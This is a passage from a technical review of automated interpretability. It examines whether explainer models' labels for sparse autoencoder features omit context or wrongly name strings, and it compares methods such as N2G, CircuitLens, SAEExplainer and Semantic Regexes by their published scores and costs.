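- **Incoherent splitting:** two features divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature fires on words beginning with "sta" except "state", and another fires only on "state".

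A classifier then extended each expert's decisions to the rest of the SAE.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a final category by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Missed syntax, by hand | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Missed syntax, with the classifier | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context, by hand | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Missed context, with the classifier | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation, with the classifier | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
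| Well-explained, with the classifier | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |

In the final totals, labels missed the context for 1.5% to 4.5% of features and the syntax for 0.4% to 7.2%. These figures depend on very few human decisions. The first expert found three cases of missed syntax and two of missed context, which the classifier turned into a syntax-to-context ratio of one to ten. For the second expert, the ratio was about five to one.

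The classifier is unlikely to tell the two errors apart. It receives 11 numbers per feature, which summarise the label scores, the agreement between explainers and the feature's activations. It does not read the labels or the examples, so it cannot determine which pattern a label omits.

To check the results, one of the researchers worked with Claude Opus 4.8 to categorise the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. It was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own decisions and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. Kim and colleagues warn that the division between missed syntax and missed context is unreliable for individual features.

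This reference set contains 16 cases of missed syntax and 11 of missed context, or 7% and 5%. If the two errors were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur about 44% of the time. The percentages can't be applied to the whole SAE, because the interface was designed to direct the experts to certain features, including ones with ambiguous classifier results.

The experts agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Only 33 features had hand labels from more than one expert. Most of the disagreements were about whether a feature was well-explained or noisy, so they give little information about the two rarer categories.

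Even perfect sorting would not produce a count of surface token bias. "Missed context" covers topic, domain and tone, so the label "the" for the mathematical "the" feature would belong there. The "don't stop" neuron is harder to place because its context is a recurring word, which an expert could reasonably count as a surface pattern and put under "missed syntax". That category also includes the opposite of surface token bias, such as a label about coffee for a feature that responds to the string "coff".

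The experts may also have wrongly marked some features with token labels as well-explained. They had 20 passages in which the feature fires, and "the word stop" fits all of them. The interface highlighted repeated phrases, which could help an expert notice "don't", but experts could not use it to test whether "don't" was necessary for the feature to fire. One expert asked for a field for entering new text to see whether the feature fires. The same expert found surface patterns easier to overlook than semantic ones, so the counts may understate how often experts missed syntax.

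Each of the three experts rated 43% to 46% of features as noisy, which is some evidence that many features have no clean description. But a feature that tracks position within a line would also look noisy to someone searching its examples for a shared word or topic.

The 2025 paper *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes a hand review of 100 labels from a specially trained explainer. A judge model had scored all of them zero because they disagreed with the original automatic labels. The reviewers attributed 43.5% of these failures to poor original labels and 27% to mistakes by the trained explainer. The review covered only disagreements, so it doesn't give an error rate for automatic labels in general, and its categories don't separate token errors from context errors.

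### Do explainers lean towards the token?

Individual cases show errors in both directions:

| The label omits the context | The label names a concept instead of a string |
|---|---|
| "O", for big O notation | "references to coffee", for "coff" |
| "or", for the slash in "coffee/tea" | "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", for "mor" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", for words after "cup of" or "drank" | "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", for "exposure" |
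| "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", for one use of "most" | "lasting, enduring, eternal states", for "forever" |

The number of known cases of each kind depends on how researchers looked for them. Ronge and colleagues searched for features whose labels mention coffee. This search favours concept labels and would miss a coffee feature labelled "cup". It also found a layer 27 feature labelled "words related to coffee" that fired on only two of the coffee terms they tried, "frappuccino" and "arabica". OpenAI's team searched for neurons that depart from their average activation on each token, a method more likely to find labels that omit the context.

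Explainers sometimes capture both the marked word and its context. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature whose label describes "would have" and similar hypothetical expressions. The feature fired most strongly on "have" after "would", and less strongly in "could have" and "would be". The label covers the marked word, the word before it and their shared function.

Whether explainers lean towards the token is a different question from which error is more common. Let *c* be the share of features that depend on context, *a* the share of those features that get a token label, and *b* the share of token-bound features that get a concept label. Leaving aside features that fit neither type, the two errors then affect these shares of all features:

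surface token bias = *c* × *a*

opposite error = (1 − *c*) × *b*

Suppose 80% of features depend on context and the other 20% are token-bound. If explainers gave token labels to 5% of the context-dependent features and concept labels to 15% of the token-bound ones, the second error would be three times as likely within its group. The first error, surface token bias, would still affect more features overall (4% versus 3%) because there are more context-dependent features.

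The best available hint about *a* and *b* comes from Cho and colleagues' check of Neuronpedia's labels for GPT-2. The labels failed to quote the top token for 36% of single-token features and quoted it for 8% of the others. If quoting the token were the same as giving a token label, explainers would be more likely to omit a token label where it fits than to give one where it doesn't. But a label can quote the token and also correctly add the context. Most of the single-token features were in layer 0, so the comparison may not hold in later layers, and it may not hold for newer explainers either.

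### What a fair estimate would need

A fair estimate requires sampling features at random, without selecting them by topic, label or score. Wang and colleagues did this but did not test whether existing labels had the right token or context.

Each sampled feature would then need texts that keep its usual token but change the context, and texts that keep the context but change the token. Ma and colleagues used both token insertions and paraphrases, but only on features already associated with reasoning. Checking labels only against activating examples is not enough, because Karne found that a label can fit those examples and still fail on other text. Someone who does not know the test results should decide whether each label names a token, a context or both.

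The sample would also have to be much larger than 50. If 5% of all features had a token label that wrongly omits the context, a sample of 50 would contain no such features about 8% of the time. Estimating that rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 460 features. Finding out which error is more common could take many more features. If one affected 5% of features and the other 7%, a study would need roughly 2,300 features for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

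Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which already writes texts of this kind, cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At that price, 460 features would cost about $180 to $780, and 2,300 about $900 to $3,900, not including people's time to check the results.

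## Which methods produce labels that state the context?

Several methods can produce the label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" where the standard pipeline would give only "the word stop". Some identify which surrounding tokens matter before writing a label, some test and revise a finished label, and others change what a label must contain. Most outperform the standard pipeline on their own tests, but those tests rarely show how much of the gain comes from adding missing context.

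It is hard to find a cheaper method than the standard pipeline. In 2024, EleutherAI put the price of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than a cent per feature in both cases.

### Replacing the surrounding tokens

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, describe a method that needs no explainer. Neuron to Graph (N2G) takes passages where a neuron fires strongly and edits them to find out which tokens the neuron can do without. For a passage containing "please don't stop now", it would go through these steps:

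1. Find the token with the highest activation, "stop", and drop everything after it.
2. Start from "stop" alone and add the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches half its original value. "Don't stop" is enough, so "please" and everything before it can go.
3. Replace each remaining context token with a meaningless padding token and calculate its importance, which is 1 − (activation after the replacement / activation before it). Without "don't", the neuron is silent, so "don't" has an importance of 1. A token with low importance becomes a wildcard: some token must stand there, but any will do.
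4. Ask DistilBERT, a small model that fills gaps in text, for substitutes for the important tokens, and keep those that leave at least half the activation. If it suggested "can't" and "must", only "can't" would survive.

The result is a graph in which "don't" and "can't" both lead to "stop". A program can use the graph to predict where the feature will fire in new text.

Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model, using ten strongly activating passages per neuron, and tested each graph on ten others. They compared the graphs with two lookup tables. The token table predicts that a neuron will fire on any token it fired on in the first ten passages, as a good token label would. The phrase table also requires the same five preceding tokens.

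| Layer | N2G: precision | N2G: recall | Token table: precision | Token table: recall | Phrase table: precision | Phrase table: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

In the last layer, about four out of five firings that the token table predicts are false. N2G nearly doubles the precision there and loses some recall, but more than half of the firings it predicts are still false. Nearly all of the phrase table's predictions are correct, but it is so narrow that it misses most of the real firings. The evaluation counted activations below half the neuron's maximum as not firing, which makes the token table look somewhat worse than it is for neurons that fire weakly on the same token elsewhere.

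The whole model took about 48 hours on one T4, a modest GPU, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

N2G is well suited to "don't stop", where the context is one of two words. It would do badly on the mathematical "the", because hundreds of words can show that a text is mathematical, and ten passages would produce a list of unrelated examples. One published graph, for a neuron in layer 4, contains "category: reptiles" and the later fragment "idae", which ends scientific names such as Gekkonidae. A reader can guess the topic, but the graph does not generalise to other words for reptiles.

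The graphs are easy to search because a program can look up a firing token together with a context token. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs with the same token in both roles and found a neuron that no token label could describe, because it fires on many unrelated tokens, provided they belong to a sequence that has occurred before.

Gao and colleagues used an improved version of N2G for their SAE features. It builds each pattern from up to 16 randomly chosen firings instead of the strongest ones, and it checks whether extra padding at the start changes the result, which would mean that the feature depends on position. The patterns vary greatly in quality. Of their two published examples, one has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the other has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

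### Tracing a firing back through attention

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, look inside the model instead of editing the text. Their method, CircuitLens, works on transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate an entire MLP layer with sparse features. When a feature fires at position *t*, CircuitLens calculates how much each attention head contributed by reading from an earlier position *s*:

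contribution = attention from *t* to *s* × match between what the head copies from *s* and what the feature responds to

In "please don't stop now", an attention head that reads from "don't" while the model processes "stop" should contribute strongly to the feature's activation. CircuitLens keeps the contributions that stand out statistically and hides all other tokens, so the explainer would see little more than "don't «stop»". This shows what caused the feature to fire, which ordinary marks leave out.

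The method then groups passages in which similar heads and earlier features contributed. The explainer labels each group separately and merges the results. For example, the method helps explain a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The words it fires on have no obvious pattern, but the traced tokens include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that it responds to things the text has already mentioned.

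Tracing can still point to the wrong word, because the vector at the position a head reads from may already contain information from earlier tokens. For the mathematical "the", a head could pick up the topic from the vector at a comma, and the explainer would then see a comma and "the".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' main score for this purpose is clarity. A language model writes texts from the label, and clarity measures how well the feature's activations separate these texts from ordinary ones. It equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so 0 means no separation. If a feature always fires with the same strength, this reduces to

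clarity = share of written texts that fire − share of ordinary texts that fire

In the worked example, where one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", the label "the word stop" would get a clarity score of roughly 0.1 (0.10 − 0.003), while the correct label would get nearly 1. Clarity can therefore reveal a token label, as generation scoring can, even though the ordinary texts are random.

The table shows clarity in some of the ten layers tested. The comparison labels come from an explainer that was given 15 strongly activating examples with ordinary marks, from the same 2.3 billion tokens of text.

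| Layer | Ordinary marks | CircuitLens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 21 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Average of all ten | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The gain can't all come from finding context. In layer 0, where most features fire on particular tokens, the gain is as large as in any other layer. In layer 12, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe as extremely context-dependent, it is only 0.10. CircuitLens also changes the prompt, instructing the explainer to count repeated words and symbols before considering their meaning. This change may help most with features tied to particular tokens. No published variant tests the effect of hiding tokens alone.

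Recording the activations for a smaller set of 24 million tokens takes five hours on an A100 GPU. Tracing then takes eight hours per 1,000 features, or about half a minute each. With the smaller set, average clarity falls to 0.40, slightly below that of the ordinary labels from the larger set. The method also needs more explainer calls, since a feature in layer 7 has 4.5 groups on average.

### A separate method for token-bound features

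Golimblevskaia and colleagues label token-bound features with a companion method, WeightLens, which uses a transcoder's weights and requires neither a text collection nor an explainer. It first lists the tokens whose input vectors match the feature unusually well, and adds tokens from earlier features that connect strongly to that feature. It then runs each token on its own through the model and keeps those that activate the feature.

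For the "don't stop" neuron, "stop" would be a candidate but would fail the last step, so WeightLens would give no label, which is better than a wrong one. A feature that fires on every "forever" would pass that step and get the label "forever".

WeightLens found labels for 59% of the features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. These percentages don't measure how many features are token-bound, for the same reason as in Dooms and Wilhelm's single-token test. One feature in layer 3 of Gemma fires on "receptor" alone, so this token passes the test. The feature also fires on plotting commands in Python code, but not on "plots" alone. A label that names only "receptor" is a token label for a feature that partly depends on context.

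The scores fit this example. WeightLens labels had higher average clarity than labels from ordinary marks (0.63 against 0.50) but lower purity (0.54 against 0.67). Purity falls when a feature also fires on text outside its label. The tokens in a WeightLens label usually activate the feature, but the label misses more of the other text that activates it.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also used WeightLens to compare the two kinds of feature, and found that Neuronpedia's labels scored worse on features that WeightLens could not label. This supports the idea that context makes labelling harder. The researchers did not split CircuitLens's scores in the same way. In four of the ten layers, the comparison labels have almost the same scores in the CircuitLens and WeightLens experiments, so both experiments probably used the same features there, all of which had a WeightLens label. Without those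 four layers and layer 0, CircuitLens raises average clarity from 0.37 to 0.49, which is probably a better guide to its value for context-dependent features.

### Reading the context from the weights

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* finds the relevant context without searching for activating examples. The method applies to neurons in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, where six attention heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text. Their combined effect on a neuron is approximately a weighted sum:

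input from the context ≈ *w*₁*c*(token 1) + *w*₂*c*(token 2) + …

Each weight *w* depends on how far back the token is, and *c* is how much that token raises or lowers the neuron's input. The method calculates *c* for every token in the vocabulary from the model's weights, using one ordinary text to set the scale. The current token is always "the", so the differences come from the context.

The tokens with the highest and lowest *c* then describe the context. For the neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, tokens such as "favour", "colour" and "London" raise the input, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it. If a standard pipeline marked "the" in British newspaper articles, the explainer would have no reason to look at the spelling of other words. The paper's threshold selects at least 100 neurons, and their token lists tend to make sense to a reader.

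This approach would work for the mathematical "the", whose list might contain "theorem" and "integer". It would not find the context of "stop", because the six heads average over many positions, so a "don't" just before "stop" would count only a little more than one in an earlier sentence. The layer also has heads that focus on nearby tokens, but the approximation leaves them out.

The calculation takes little compute, but a person still has to turn each list into a label. The paper does not compare the scores of these labels with those of labels from a standard pipeline. The method would be difficult to extend to later layers because the vectors there already mix information from many tokens.

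### Testing a label and revising it

Bills and colleagues used a simple form of revision in 2023. They had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to a label, recorded the neuron's activations on them, and asked GPT-4 to revise the label. For the label "the word stop", almost any ordinary sentence containing "stop" would be a counterexample. If the neuron doesn't activate on nine out of ten uses of the word, one sentence has a 90% chance of refuting the label, and three sentences have a 99.9% chance.

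Revision raised the simulation scores, but these scores hardly penalise token labels, so the increase doesn't show that the revised labels contained more context. Refuting the label "the word stop" is also easier than finding a better one. If the neuron doesn't activate on "please stop", that label is wrong, but the example doesn't show whether activation requires "don't", any negation, or a particular kind of sentence.

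Comparing several labels helps identify the context. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, an agent that proposes several explanations for each feature, designs inputs to test them, and refines them. One explanation for the "stop" neuron might be "'stop' after a negation" and another "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'". The sentence "I never stop" would distinguish them because it contains a negation but neither "don't" nor "can't".

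An agent that revises labels needs a score that penalises the original mistake. Otherwise it may replace good labels with worse ones, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent sometimes did. The gains from Liu and colleagues' agent are stronger evidence for revision because its score includes near misses, although a near miss may not contain the feature's usual token.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses the lack of good counterexamples by selecting sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For "please don't stop now", a close match could be "please stop now", which refutes the label "the word stop" because it contains the word without activating the feature. Another close match could be "please keep going", which doesn't refute the label because the label correctly predicts no activation there.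 Selecting by similarity should produce more useful counterexamples than random sampling, but it doesn't guarantee that they contain the token named in the label.

They also divide labels into components and refine them through a branching search. Separate components should help with features that respond to several unrelated things, where a single phrase easily becomes too broad. They report that both changes improve the labels and that the harder sentences reveal biases in existing methods. All of these approaches need extra computation, because every revision requires more calls to a language model and each new test sentence must be run through the model under study.

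### Training an explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses the results of such tests to train the explainer to write better labels without new tests for each feature. The explainer is a version of the model under study. The method adds the feature's direction to the explainer's activity at a placeholder in its prompt. The prompt contains no passages or marked tokens, which removes one possible cause of token labels. However, the explainer first learns to write labels by imitating Neuronpedia's, so it may start with the same bias.

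The next stage corrects the labels:

1. The explainer writes six labels for a feature.
2. Another language model writes four short texts from each label.
3. Each label's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts.
4. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the highest-scoring label and less likely to write a clearly weaker one.
5. The improved explainer writes new labels, and the process runs once more.

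For the "stop" neuron, texts written from the correct label would always activate the feature. If each text written from "the word stop" has a 10% chance of containing "don't stop" or "can't stop", the chance that at least one of four does so is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

The token label scores the same as the correct label in 34% of cases and lower in the other 66%, so training should discourage token labels overall. Averaging the four activations would discourage them more reliably than taking the highest.

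The main test is generation scoring with ten new texts per label. A text counts only if it raises the feature's activation to at least half of its recorded maximum. The test covers 300 features per layer that were not in the explainer's training data.

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia's default labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels | *SAEExplainer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21% | 40% | 46% |
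| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 28% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 34% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 28% | 50% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 38% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16% | 19% | 27% |

The trained explainer did best in every case. The default labels came from GPT-4o mini, and for Gemma 2 9B and Llama, labels from Claude, a stronger model without special training, closed most of the gap. The trained explainer's advantage over Claude is about 3 to 9 percentage points.

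For an 8B or 9B model, training takes about nine to eleven hours per layer on one A100. Most of this time goes into building the training data. With 5,000 features, each round requires 120,000 short texts. Labelling more features in the same layer then takes little compute, but each new layer in these experiments needed its own training.

*SAEVerbalizer* also trains an explainer on feature directions, but its rules for choosing training features favour local patterns. The model that filters the features must check that the evidence stays "localized around the marked span", and must not reward labels that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. These rules keep out vague labels, but they may also exclude features like the mathematical "the", which could help the explainer learn to state a wider context.

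### Adding what the feature promotes

A label can also include a feature's effect on the model's predictions. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) add the tokens that a feature makes more likely to come next. One way to find these tokens is to multiply the feature's output direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activity into a score for each token, then take the tokens with the highest scores. This takes one matrix multiplication, so it adds almost no computation.

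For the mathematical "the", the promoted tokens would include "denominator" and "theorem", which indicate the context when the marked token alone does not. The benefit is less certain for "stop", because the neuron might promote "believing" or "until", and an explainer could not confidently infer "don't" from these.

Promoted tokens can also lead an explainer to include context in the label that the feature doesn't need. Golimblevskaia and colleagues' explainer prompt includes an example feature with the activating token "on" and the promoted token "behalf", and gives the label as "The token 'on' in the context of 'on behalf of'". But "behalf" comes after "on", so it can't have caused the feature to fire. The feature could fire on every "on" and make "behalf" slightly more likely each time, in which case the label is too narrow.

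Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels improve when they combine activating and promoted tokens. Later results are mixed. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues added promoted tokens to WeightLens labels, average clarity fell from 0.63 to 0.56, but the features they labeled all fire on isolated tokens, so there was less context to add. In CircuitLens, adding the parts of the output that a feature had influenced raised clarity only from 0.60 to 0.62.

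*SAEExplainer* describes two scores from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' work. For the input score, a language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first five have the higher average activation. The label "the word stop" would pass if one of its first five sentences contained "don't stop" or "can't stop", which has about a 41% chance of happening. For the output score, a judge reads three sets of text, each generated while a different feature is strengthened, and has to pick the set that fits the label. This could help catch a concept label wrongly given to a string feature, but Ronge and colleagues' "coff" feature would probably pass as a coffee feature because strengthening it made Llama mention coffee.

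### A label language with a context operator

English makes it easy to leave the context out without anyone noticing. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a small formal language in which the explainer has to choose between a string and a concept, and can state the context separately. They based it on patterns they found by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia. Its main elements are:

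| Element | What it matches |
|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string, such as "color" |
| Lexeme | The forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | Words from an area of meaning, such as "red" and "blue" for colour |
| Context | Any of the above, but only in a certain kind of text |

The explainer can also put elements in sequence or offer alternatives. The "don't stop" neuron would get the label

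`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol can't:])[:symbol stop:]`

and the mathematical "the" would get

`@{:context mathematics:}([:symbol the:])`

The same language distinguishes the string "coff" from the field of coffee, so it also addresses the opposite error. A program could count the token labels in a dictionary by finding those that consist of a single symbol or lexeme, without anyone reading them. Further tests would show which of those labels are wrong.

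But the language doesn't give the explainer any new evidence. Boggust and colleagues' explainer saw the ten examples that activated a feature most strongly, with the firing tokens marked, and none where the feature didn't fire. It could still produce the label `[:symbol stop:]`.

On 100 features per layer from three SAEs, the formal labels scored about as well as English ones and were more consistent. When the explainer labelled the same feature from different random examples, it produced the identical formal label 34% of the time, compared with 12% for an OpenAI-style method and 0% for a Delphi-style one. The formal labels were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 for the OpenAI-style method and 139 for the Delphi-style one. Producing them costs about the same as running an ordinary pipeline because only the prompt changes.

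Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people could use the labels by giving 24 AI experts the labels for 12 GPT-2 features. For each feature, they asked for three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. For nine of the 12 features, the experts separated activating phrases from near misses at least as well with the formal labels as with the English ones. All 12 features had accurate labels in both forms, so the study measures how well people understand an accurate label, not how often the explainer finds one.

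### Which silent text did the tests use?

None of these evaluations relies on passages chosen because they contain the feature's usual token without activating the feature. The closest substitutes are texts similar to the activating ones and near misses that people write.

| Method | Text used to detect false predictions | Separate result for context-dependent features |
|---|---|---|
| N2G | The rest of ten long activating passages, where the same token may recur | No, only by layer |
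| CircuitLens | Random text | Only for the labels it is compared with |
| WeightLens | Random text | No, it labels only features that fire on an isolated token |
| Attention decomposition | No label score | It selects only context-dependent neurons |
| OpenAI's revision | Random excerpts and silent tokens in activating ones | No |
| Close negatives | Silent sentences similar to activating ones | An analysis of complexity by layer |
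| *SAEExplainer* | Unrelated sentences, and similar silent texts in a human test | No, only by layer |
| Output-based labels | Neutral sentences | Not part of the scores |
| Semantic regexes | Random text, and near misses in the user study | No, only by layer |

*SAEExplainer* reports a human test that comes fairly close to measuring whether labels state the context. Three people each read labels for 50 features and decided which of two similar texts activated the feature. They were right 87% of the time with the trained explainer's labels, 81% with Claude's and 62% with Neuronpedia's default labels, where guessing would give 50%. The trained explainer's lead over Claude was nine judgements out of 150, which could easily be chance, but its lead over the default labels was much larger. However, if the text that doesn't activate the feature has a similar meaning but lacks the feature's word,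 a label that names only that word is enough to give the right answer.

### Labels that become too narrow or too long

Like generation scoring, methods that reward a label for producing activating text can favour labels that are too narrow. In an example from *SAEExplainer*, one feature's label began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature enough. After training, the label referred to the building and commissioning of ships, "particularly for ships of the Royal Navy", and all ten texts succeeded. This shows that Royal Navy ships activate the feature, but not whether French or American ships do too.

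Choosing among more candidates strengthens this pressure. When the researchers raised the number of candidate labels per feature from two to ten, the share of texts that activated the feature went up, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the output. They attributed this to the labels' narrower meaning and settled on six candidates.

The same problem can be harder to see in a long label. Another label lists the Dart programming language, one of its libraries, a particular file, a class called "Zone", and the terms "async" and "Future". A sentence containing nearly all of these activated the feature far above its previously recorded maximum. The label therefore includes something that matters, but a reader can't tell which items are necessary. Removing one item at a time from the sentence, as N2G does with tokens, would show which items could be cut from the label.

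CircuitLens limits its final labels to fewer than 30 words, and the formal language is designed to keep labels short. Boggust and colleagues found in a user study that short labels can help or hurt. One feature fires on forms of the phrase "expected to". Its English label added that the phrase indicates anticipation. This misled a participant, who chose a sentence about the phrase itself as a near miss even though the feature fired strongly on it. The formal label left out this unnecessary context and was easier to use.

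For another feature, the formal label was `[:field days of the week:]`. Many participants wrote a single word, such as "Monday", and the feature barely fired because it responds to days of the week in full sentences. The English label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases, which activated the feature much more strongly.
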